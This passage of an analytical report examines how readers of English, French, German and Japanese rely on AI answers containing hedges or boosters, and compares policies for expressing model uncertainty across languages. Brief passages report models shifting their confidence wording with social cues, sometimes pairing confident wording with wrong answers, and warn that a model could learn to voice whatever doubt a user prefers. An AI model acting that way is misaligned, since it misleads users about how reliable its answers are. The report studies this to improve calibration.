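|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66.3% | 11.3% | 7.5% |
| French | 54.5% | 16.0% | 8.7% |
| German | 61.9% | 15.4% | 9.5% |
| Japanese | 78.9% | 14.9% | 11.7% |

Japanese–English bilinguals relied more on Japanese replies than on English ones for all three kinds of marker, including hedges. German–English bilinguals relied less on boosters in German than in English.

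The 12-point gap between French and English is partly a comparison between different people, because the English rate of 66.3% is an average over all three groups of bilinguals. When Rathi and colleagues compared each person's choices in the two languages, French markers had roughly the same effect as English ones. The French–English group therefore probably relied less on boosters in both languages.

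This also affects the Japanese result. If the French–English group relied on about 55% of English boosters, the other two groups must have averaged about 72% in English for the overall figure to be 66%. If the Japanese–English group was near that average, its rate was about 7 points higher in Japanese, not 13 as the table suggests. The comparison within individuals still shows an increase, but the table can't show its size.

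### The risk of accepting a wrong answer

Rathi and colleagues call the product in the last column the overreliance risk. For English it is 0.663 × 0.1126 = 0.075, and for Japanese 0.789 × 0.1485 = 0.117. Of 100 boosted answers, readers would accept seven or eight wrong ones in English and about 12 in Japanese. The risk was much higher for the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, at 25% in English and 55% in Japanese.

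For GPT-4o, the risk was 1.57 times as high in Japanese as in English. The error rate of boosted answers was 1.32 times as high and reliance was 1.19 times as high, so more of the difference comes from the model than from the readers. In French, the higher error rate outweighed the lower reliance, so the risk was also higher than in English.

The measure covers only answers that contain a booster, so it ignores how often readers see one. Boosters made up 42% of GPT-4o's markers in English, so English readers would accept about 3.2 boosted errors per 100 answers with a marker (42 × 0.075). Japanese readers would accept fewer if boosters appeared in less than about 27% of the Japanese answers with a marker (27 × 0.117 is also about 3.2). Hedges made up 59% of the Japanese markers, so boosters made up at most 41%, and readers of either language could accept more boosted errors than the other.

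Errors in the other answers count too. The number of wrong answers that readers accept, per answer, is

$$A = \sum_k s_k\, e_k\, r_k$$

where *s*ₖ is the share of answers with marker type *k*, *e*ₖ is the share of those that are wrong and *r*ₖ is the reliance rate for that type. The next table works through an example for 100 answers, with Japanese boosters set at the break-even share of 27%. It assumes that answers with markers were wrong as often as GPT-4o's answers overall, and that hedged and moderate answers had the same error rate. The reliance rates for boosters are the measured ones. The others are invented: 20% for hedges and 45% for moderate markers in English, and 30% and 50% in Japanese.

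| Marker | English answers | Wrong | Wrong and accepted | Japanese answers | Wrong | Wrong and accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | 4 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 59 | 15.3 | 4.6 |
| Moderate | 54 | 13.3 | 6.0 | 14 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| Booster | 42 | 4.7 | 3.1 | 27 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| Total | 100 | 19.0 | 9.3 | 100 | 22.9 | 9.6 |

In both languages, most of the errors are in answers without a booster. The Japanese total depends heavily on how often readers accept hedged answers. If they accepted 20% of them, as in the English example, the total would fall to 8.0, below the English total. If they accepted 40%, it would rise to 11.1. The finding that people relied more on hedged answers in Japanese may therefore matter more than the finding about boosters, although the published risk measure leaves out reliance on hedged answers.

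Answers without any marker could matter even more. GPT-4o omitted the marker in 71% of its English replies and 23% of its Japanese ones. If the English replies without markers were plain answers with the usual error rate of 19%, and readers accepted them at least as often as boosted ones, readers would accept about nine wrong plain answers per 100 replies, compared with about one wrong answer with a booster.

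### Openings without answers

The risk measure multiplies a reliance rate by an error rate, but the two rates come from different questions. Participants judged replies to geography trivia, while the error rates come from exam questions in dozens of subjects. GPT-4o may answer geography trivia more reliably than questions about medicine or law, in which case relying on it for geography would be more reasonable than the risk measure suggests. People might also rely on it less for exam subjects they have studied.

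The participants saw only the opening of each reply, which isolates the effect of the marker but removes everything else that could reveal a mistake. Multiplying reliance by the error rate also assumes that people accept wrong answers as often as right ones. In Kim and colleagues' study, participants who saw answers without hedges agreed with about 89% of the AI's right answers and 67% of its wrong ones. Seeing the complete answer might therefore lower the risk of relying on a wrong one, because readers can reject an answer that looks implausible, but it might also raise that risk, since Steyvers and colleagues found that long explanations make even wrong answers more convincing.

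Japanese word order creates another difficulty. An English reply can stop after "It must be...", but most of GPT-4o's Japanese markers follow the answer, as in *X ni chigainai* ("it must be X"), so a reply that stopped before the answer would usually lose its marker too. Rathi and colleagues do not explain how they adapted the test. If the Japanese replies used a placeholder for the answer, they may have looked more complete than the English ones, which could have affected how much readers relied on them.

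People may also say "I'll look it up myself later" and then not do it. In a study by Kim and colleagues, participants reported reading the AI's linked sources for 64% to 72% of questions, depending on the group, but clicked on a link for only 31% to 35%. Some may have read just the titles of the links. Actual reliance could likewise be higher than the choices in the bilingual experiment suggest.

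### Why Japanese boosters seem strong in one study and weak in another

In Terranova and colleagues' study, Japanese speakers gave confident phrases a lower probability than speakers of the other six languages did. If all readers relied on an answer once its probability passed the same threshold, Japanese readers should rely on confidently phrased answers less often. In the bilingual experiment, they relied on them more often.

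The most likely explanation is that the two studies used different phrases. Japanese annotators had rated Rathi and colleagues' boosters 6 or 7 out of 7 for certainty. The most common included *X ni chigainai* and *X da to kakushin shite iru* ("I am convinced that it's X"). The confident phrases that GPT-5 mini wrote for Terranova and colleagues may have been milder in Japanese than in other languages. Japanese readers could therefore find the first set strong and the second mild without the two results conflicting.

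A similar mismatch may explain the result for hedges. Rathi and colleagues write that people were more likely to discount Japanese hedges than "their translated English counterparts", but the researchers chose the phrases separately from GPT-4o's output in each language. The most common English hedges were phrases such as "It could be" and "It might be". In Japanese, the most common was *X da to omou* ("I think it's X"). If a bilingual reader takes *to omou* as stronger than "it might be", relying on it more often is a correct response to a stronger phrase and need not mean ignoring any doubt.

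The tasks also differed, since Terranova and colleagues' annotators judged only how sure the model seemed. A Japanese speaker could rate a phrase as 75% sure, assume the model was being modest and use the answer anyway. Someone else could rate an English phrase as 85% sure and still look the answer up because they distrust models that sound confident.

Rathi and colleagues suggest that Japanese readers discount hedges because hedges are so common. By the same reasoning, Japanese readers might give boosters extra weight. If speakers seldom claim to be certain, a listener may conclude that someone who does has good reason to. This would explain why readers rely heavily on answers with either kind of marker, but not why Japanese annotators gave confident phrases low probabilities, unless those phrases really were milder.

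The participants may also have differed. The Japanese ratings came from nine native speakers with a working knowledge of English. The bilingual experiment required self-reported advanced proficiency, but the paper does not report how many participants had grown up speaking Japanese. People who had learned it later might miss some of the doubt in a Japanese hedge. A study could separate these explanations by asking the same bilinguals to judge, for each phrase, how likely the answer is to be right and whether they would use it.

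### Evidence from other countries

The bilingual experiment appears to be the only one to vary hedges and boosters in several languages and measure how much readers rely on a model's answers. It covers four languages with plenty of training data. It left out Mandarin, where GPT-4o's overconfidence rate was highest, because the model produced too few hedges in Mandarin to test. No one seems to have measured reliance in a comparable way for languages such as Swahili and Yoruba, in which models tend to make more mistakes.

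A few other studies compare how people in different countries respond to AI, without varying how it expresses doubt. Two of them show that people's trust in AI does not always match their behaviour, which makes it more plausible that Japanese readers would rely on phrases they rate as only moderately certain. In *AI as a Source of Scientific Information*, Liu showed 671 people in Japan and the United States the same scientific messages, labelled as coming from ChatGPT or a human expert. Only the Americans rated the AI as less credible than the expert, yet the messages changed opinions less in Japan.

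*Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) reports a similar split among 6,896 people in 12 countries. They generally trusted human advisers more than AI on moral questions, but still tended to shift their judgements towards the AI's advice.

Other results suggest that reliance varies with social norms. In *Reliance on AI in Augmented Strategic Decision-Making* (2026), 172 managers in seven countries responded to written business scenarios. Those in "tighter" cultures, where people follow strict shared norms, relied more on AI, and a government endorsement increased their reliance further. The sample averages about 25 managers per country, which is little basis for ranking individual countries. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), which compared Indian and American writers, argues that trust in AI and reliance on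 it are cultural characteristics.

The most relevant experiment on wording used emails. *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (2026) gave Japanese and American participants AI drafts in either an indirect or a direct style and measured how much of each draft they kept. On this measure, Japanese participants averaged 0.904 for indirect drafts, which matched their own conventions, and 0.869 for direct ones. Americans averaged 0.945 for direct drafts and 0.937 for indirect ones, which was not a significant difference. If the same applies to factual answers, Japanese readers could accept an answer because its hedging sounds natural, even when the hedge is meant to make them check it.

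## Whether one policy can serve readers of different languages and cultures

Suppose a company offers the same assistant in English and Japanese and wants to warn readers of both equally well when an answer may be wrong. It has to decide what to keep the same in both languages. The table compares four policies.

| Policy | What stays the same | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Translate one set of phrases | The dictionary meaning of the wording | The likelihood readers attach to it |
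| Use one internal threshold | The confidence score below which the model hedges or declines to answer | How often the answers above the threshold are right |
| Follow local conventions | How closely the model's hedging resembles that of local speakers | How much a hedge reveals about the answer |
| Aim for the same likelihood in the reader's mind | The probability that the average reader takes from the answer | The wording, and how often it includes a hedge |

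No published experiment appears to have compared all four on readers of several languages, so the arguments for each rely on calculations and on studies of its parts.

Translating one set of phrases is the easiest policy to run, because the company needs only one list. The IPCC did this with its probability words, and typical readers in China took the translation of "likely" to mean 50%.

### Choosing phrases by how readers understand them

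To give readers the same likelihood in every language, the company would first ask native speakers what probability they attach to each phrase the model may use. When the model has confidence *c* in an answer in language *L*, it would then choose the phrase with the closest average reading:

$$w^*(c, L) = \arg\min_{w \in W_L} \bigl|\mu_L(w) - c\bigr|$$

*W*ₗ is the list of phrases for that language, and μₗ(*w*) is the average probability that its readers attach to phrase *w*.

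Suppose English readers take "it must be" to mean 90%, "I think it's" 70% and "it may be" 45%. Japanese readers take the nearest equivalents, *ni chigainai*, *to omou* and *kamoshirenai*, to mean 80%, 55% and 35%. (All six values are invented.)

| Model's confidence | English phrase | Translated into Japanese | Chosen by Japanese readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | it must be (90%) | *ni chigainai* (80%) | *ni chigainai* (80%) |
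| 70% | I think it's (70%) | *to omou* (55%) | *ni chigainai* (80%) |
| 50% | it may be (45%) | *kamoshirenai* (35%) | *to omou* (55%) |

Choosing phrases by how readers interpret them improves calibration by cutting the average gap between the model's confidence and Japanese readers' from 13 points to 8. But it worsens discrimination, because the model now uses *ni chigainai* at both 90% and 70%, and Japanese readers can't tell those answers apart. A longer list would solve this if it included a Japanese phrase that readers take to mean about 70%.

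The method also needs an accurate *c*, because even a well-chosen phrase will mislead readers if the model is overconfident.

Terranova and colleagues have published the 560 phrases that native speakers of seven languages rated, which a company could use as a starting point. Their program estimates how readers would interpret a new phrase by looking up similar rated ones. Its average error was 7.5 points, compared with 15 for a small language model trained on the ratings and 18 for a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. They warn that the program may judge similarity by English standards, which could distort its estimates for languages in which people hedge very differently. All seven languages have plenty of text available, so a company that wanted to add a language with less, such as Swahili or Yoruba, would have to collect its own ratings.

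### When readers disagree about a phrase

Choosing by averages ignores how much readers disagree. If readers' interpretations *r* of a phrase have average μ and standard deviation σ, their average squared distance from the model's confidence is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(r-c)^2\bigr] = (\mu - c)^2 + \sigma^2$$

Suppose the model is 70% confident and can use one of two phrases. Half the readers take phrase A to mean 45% and the other half take it to mean 95%, an average of exactly 70%. The same two groups take phrase B to mean 52% and 72%, an average of 62%. The formula above uses only averages, so it would select A. But readers' interpretations are typically 25 points away from 70% for A and about 13 points away for B, measured as the square root of the average squared distance.

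The choice of phrase affects whether people check the answer. A reader who needs 90% certainty before skipping a check should check this answer. Half of such readers would skip the check if they saw phrase A, but none would if they saw phrase B. A better method would therefore minimise the whole right-hand side of the equation, including the spread.

Even this method can't make the typical error smaller than the spread in readers' interpretations. If ordinary readers disagree about every available phrase as much as the intelligence analysts in Ho and colleagues' study disagreed about "unlikely", careful word choice can correct the average interpretation, but many readers will still be far from the intended meaning.

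### One threshold for every language

A single internal threshold needs no data about readers, but it treats languages unequally if the model's calibration differs between them. Suppose a model hedges whenever its confidence is below 60%. In each of three languages, it answers 50 easy questions, getting 80% right, and 50 hard ones, getting 50% right. Only its confidence differs between the languages.

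| Calibration in the language | Confidence, easy | Confidence, hard | Answers hedged | Right answers hedged | Wrong answers without a hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 80% | 50% | 50 | 25 | 10 |
| 25 points underconfident | 55% | 25% | 100 | 65 | 0 |
| 15 points overconfident | 95% | 65% | 0 | 0 | 35 |

In the underconfident language, every answer has a hedge, so the hedges don't help readers decide which answers to check. In the overconfident language, readers get no warning about the 35 wrong answers. If the model declined to answer below the threshold instead of hedging, readers of the underconfident language would get no answers, even though 65 of the answers would have been right.

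Both problems occur in real models. LLaMA3 was underconfident in most languages other than English, and Aya was overconfident in all of them. In this example, correcting the scores separately for each language, as LACE does, would let the same threshold work for all three. Having the model reason in English might also reduce the differences before any correction.

### Who bears the cost of a shared threshold

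Companies also use a model's confidence to decide which questions to send to a more expensive model. Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, tested this in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu. A small model answered each multiple-choice question first. If the probabilities of its top two options were close, the question went to a larger model from the same family.

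The researchers pooled the questions in all four languages and sent the half with the narrowest gaps to the larger model, which amounts to using one threshold for every language. They compared this with an equal quota, which sent half the questions in each language to the larger model. The table gives averages over three model families and three tests.

| Language | Sent to the larger model, shared threshold | Accuracy, shared threshold | Accuracy, equal quotas |
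|---|---|---|---|
| English | 44.0% | 61.1% | 62.5% |
| Bangla | 53.0% | 49.1% | 48.5% |
| Hindi | 50.9% | 51.9% | 51.6% |
| Urdu | 52.1% | 47.9% | 47.6% |

On average, English speakers got less help under the shared threshold and lost 1.35 points of accuracy, while speakers of the other languages gained up to half a point. But English was still about 9 points ahead of the next language, so that loss might be acceptable under a policy meant to help those with the least accurate answers.

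The averages hide large differences between settings. With Qwen3 on the reading test, the share of questions sent to the larger model differed by 30 points between the most and least favoured languages. English got the least help in five of the nine combinations of test and model family, Bangla in three and Urdu in one. A company therefore couldn't assume that a shared threshold always favours the same language.

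Confidence was also a poor guide on the hardest test, a set of exam questions, where it was barely better than chance at identifying errors that the larger model would correct (AUROC 0.51). Even among the fifth of answers with the highest confidence, the small models got 63% to 86% wrong, depending on the family. On such questions, speakers of a language can lose access to the larger model even though they need it just as much. The small models had only 1 to 4 billion parameters, so these error rates are weak evidence about current commercial systems.

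Giving each language an equal quota makes sense for the larger model's time, which is limited, but less sense for hedges, because speakers of a language in which more answers are wrong need more warnings.

### Following local conventions

A model that hedges as local speakers do may sound more natural, and in the email experiment, Japanese participants kept more of the text in drafts written in a familiar, indirect style. But any target for how often to hedge limits how much readers can learn from a hedge. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 answers right. If it hedges 20 answers, those could in principle be exactly the 20 it got wrong. If it hedges 60 to match a local norm, at least 40 of the hedged answers must be right, however well the model can predict its own errors. Readers would then have good reason to ignore its hedges.

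Language models already adjust how they express uncertainty to social cues. Ulmer and colleagues asked six commercial models the same 250 trivia questions in different imagined relationships, such as an employee trying to impress a boss, a suspect under interrogation or a citizen addressing a monarch. Without such a relationship, most models expressed no uncertainty, or expressed it only in words or only in numbers. In strictly hierarchical settings, they almost always expressed uncertainty, often in both words and numbers.

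The calibration of the models' words and numbers varied drastically from one relationship to another, even though the questions were the same. In some cases, models attached boosters to right answers and hedges to wrong ones, as they should, but in others they did the reverse. If a model picks up similar cues from Japanese honorifics or a German user's directness, its hedging could change even when its answers are just as reliable.

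### Fitting uncertainty to the reader

Ulmer and colleagues nevertheless argue that models should learn from how people express doubt, an idea they call anthropomimetic (human-imitating) uncertainty. People talk to conversational systems much as they talk to each other, and they expect similar signals. The researchers think some tendency to treat models as human is probably inevitable, and that familiar expressions of uncertainty can reduce the resulting misunderstandings.

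Part of the proposal is that a model should use similar expressions for similarly likely answers across conversations. Readers could then learn what "probably" means in its answers, as listeners can with a particular person.

The proposal also includes fitting the message to each person's existing knowledge and tolerance for risk. Ulmer and colleagues suggest that a model could learn from a user's past actions. The subject also affects how people interpret a word. They read "possible" as a higher likelihood for deafness than for insomnia, perhaps because they expect a speaker to soften bad news.

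Consistency and personalisation can conflict. If a model learns that one user ignores "probably" and switches to a weaker word for that user, other readers will think the new answer expresses less confidence than one that says "probably". A company can resolve this by keeping the confidence score fixed and adapting only the wording. Otherwise the model might learn to express whatever level of doubt the user likes. Ulmer and colleagues cite evidence that a user's uncertainty can already influence the model's.

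### Numbers beside words

Adding numerical ranges helped readers of climate reports in all 24 countries that Budescu and colleagues studied. For chatbots, the largest recent experiment found much weaker effects. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 adult AI users in the United States a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about caring for a snake plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some participants saw a right answer and others a wrong one. The answer came with one of six displays:

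- no indicator
- a label for high or low confidence
- a percentage (85% or 30%)
- a more prominent chat bubble with the same label
- icons for the sources
- source icons with confident or doubtful wording

Before participants learned whether the answer was right, they trusted the chatbot slightly more when it expressed confidence with labels than with percentages (0.13 standard deviations), though more trust isn't an advantage when the answer is wrong. The level of confidence also had little effect. On a five-point scale, participants rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 when the chatbot expressed high confidence and 3.62 when it expressed low confidence, although an answer marked "30%" should arguably have been rated much lower.

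Warren and colleagues assigned high and low confidence to answers regardless of whether they were right, so the signals couldn't help anyone find the errors. The experiment measures how strongly people react to a signal, but it can't show whether accurate signals would improve decisions.

Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer made a significant difference to their trust, but the level of confidence did. Among participants who had seen a confidence signal, trust fell by an average of 0.57 points after a high-confidence signal and 0.41 after a low-confidence one. Warren and colleagues suggest that cautious signals may be safer for this reason. The result also counts against making a model sound surer in a language just because its speakers use more boosters.

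In interviews with eight American users, Warren and colleagues found that people understood "confidence" in conflicting ways. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source, and one thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked the answer. A percentage can stay the same across languages, but its label has to be translated, and a Japanese or Hindi word for "confidence" could add further meanings that a study limited to the United States can't reveal. "About 7 in 10 answers like this are right" would be clearer, if someone had measured the figure.

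Ulmer and colleagues give further reasons for caution about numbers. People often prefer to receive uncertainty as a number, even though they prefer to express it in words. But a figure such as 73% suggests precision that the model may not have, and readers who are uncomfortable with numbers may misunderstand it. Numbers that models write themselves are also often badly calibrated. Pairing a familiar phrase with a rounded figure based on measured accuracy would avoid some of these problems.

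### Visual signals

Colours and bars might convey uncertainty without relying on language. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* tested three displays with 192 people who answered difficult medical questions with a model's help. The displays were a bar showing the uncertainty of the whole answer, a diagram giving a percentage for each step in the argument, and red shading on individual words, with darker shades for greater uncertainty.

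The shaded words made people agree with the model more often. The diagram led them to check less elsewhere, apparently because they relied on the uncertainty display instead. None of the displays reliably made people's answers more accurate, though the questions may have been too hard for any display to help much.

Shading also depends on language. The program averaged the token probabilities within each word, but Japanese and Chinese don't put spaces between words, so a designer would have to choose where each word begins and ends. A model that gives lower probabilities in Hindi than in English would also produce more red in Hindi, even when its answers were equally reliable. The company would still have to correct the scores for each language before turning them into colours.

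### Objections to adapting by language

Language is a poor guide to culture, since speakers of one language differ by country and by age. How much adapting by language still helps depends on how large the differences between groups are relative to the variation among individuals. If two groups differ by 8 points on average and individuals within each have a standard deviation of 25, roughly as with the intelligence analysts and "unlikely", correcting for the group reduces the typical error only from about 26 points to 25, which is hardly worth the trouble. If readers interpret a translated phrase as 20 points lower than the original, with a standard deviation of 16, as with the French version of "likely" in Rakotondravony and colleagues' study, choosing a better phrase reduces the error from about 26 points to 16. Adapting by language is most useful for correcting bad translations, which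 can be done without assumptions about readers' culture.

Many people also use a model in their second language. A Japanese speaker reading an English answer might apply the conventions of English, Japanese or both. The bilingual experiment gives some support for following the conventions of the answer's language, since the same people relied on Japanese and English replies differently. But its participants reported advanced proficiency, and German-speaking accountants often gave English terms different probabilities than Americans did. A measured number beside the phrase would help these readers most. Bilingual users could also notice if the model wrote "I think" in English and the equivalent of "it must be" in Japanese for the same level of confidence, and might reasonably ask which was true.

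Adaptation can turn into stereotyping if a company assumes that Japanese users want vagueness or that Germans want bluntness. The evidence for such national habits is too weak to build into a product. It is better to measure how readers interpret particular phrases and adapt to that. A setting for plainer or more detailed warnings would also let users choose for themselves, so the system wouldn't have to guess their background. Learning from each user's behaviour would rely less on group averages, but it takes many observations, and the behaviour can be ambiguous. For example, a user who never checks answers may be careless rather than well served by the warnings.

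Finally, a model that copies polite hedges can hide real doubt, because readers can't tell whether a hedge is there for politeness or because the answer is uncertain. But politeness doesn't require hedging. Japanese verb endings such as *desu* and *masu* are polite without weakening a claim, and an English answer can open with "I'm sorry to say" before stating a fact plainly. A model could follow local manners in this way and keep hedges such as *kamoshiremasen* ("may be") for answers that may be wrong.

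### What developers' rules require

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, gives detailed guidance on uncertainty (OpenAI, 2025). It tells models to express doubt when this would or should change what the user does, and to be more explicit when they are less sure or when a mistake could cause serious harm. It ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

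This ranking leads to thresholds once the outcomes have values. OpenAI gives only the order, but suppose the five outcomes are worth 3, 2, 0, −1 and −4 points. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected scores are

$$\text{confident: } 3p - 4(1-p), \qquad \text{hedged: } 2p - (1-p), \qquad \text{no answer: } 0$$

Hedging then scores better on average than silence when *p* is above 1/3, and a confident answer scores better than a hedged one when *p* is above 3/4. If a confident mistake loses 10 points instead of 4, the higher threshold rises to 9/10. The calculation doesn't depend on language, so the same thresholds could apply everywhere. But *p* is the true chance of being right, and a model that used uncorrected confidence scores instead would treat languages as unequally as in the earlier example.

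Under OpenAI's guidance, the model should by default use conversational wording and avoid percentages unless a user or developer asks for them. This keeps answers natural and avoids false precision, but it leaves out the numbers that made readers' interpretations more alike across countries. The guidance also groups "I think", "I believe" and "It might be" together as examples of wording for when the model has a leading guess that could well be wrong. Basing a policy on readers' interpretations would require testing how readers understand each of these phrases in every language.

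Under the same version, the model should also provide proper cultural context when it presents less mainstream traditions. That rule concerns the content of an answer, not how sure it should sound. According to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), OpenAI has since added a section to the document called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", in the August 2026 update. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* describes the document as a formal framework for how the company wants its models to behave, and the models may fall short of it.

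Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks Claude to be honest, and the blogger thezvi, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, lists "calibrated" among the forms of honesty the constitution covers. Anthropic's study found that Claude's candour varied between languages, so the company would have to compare Claude's wording with the accuracy of its answers in each language to find out whether a rule about calibrated language works equally well in all of them.
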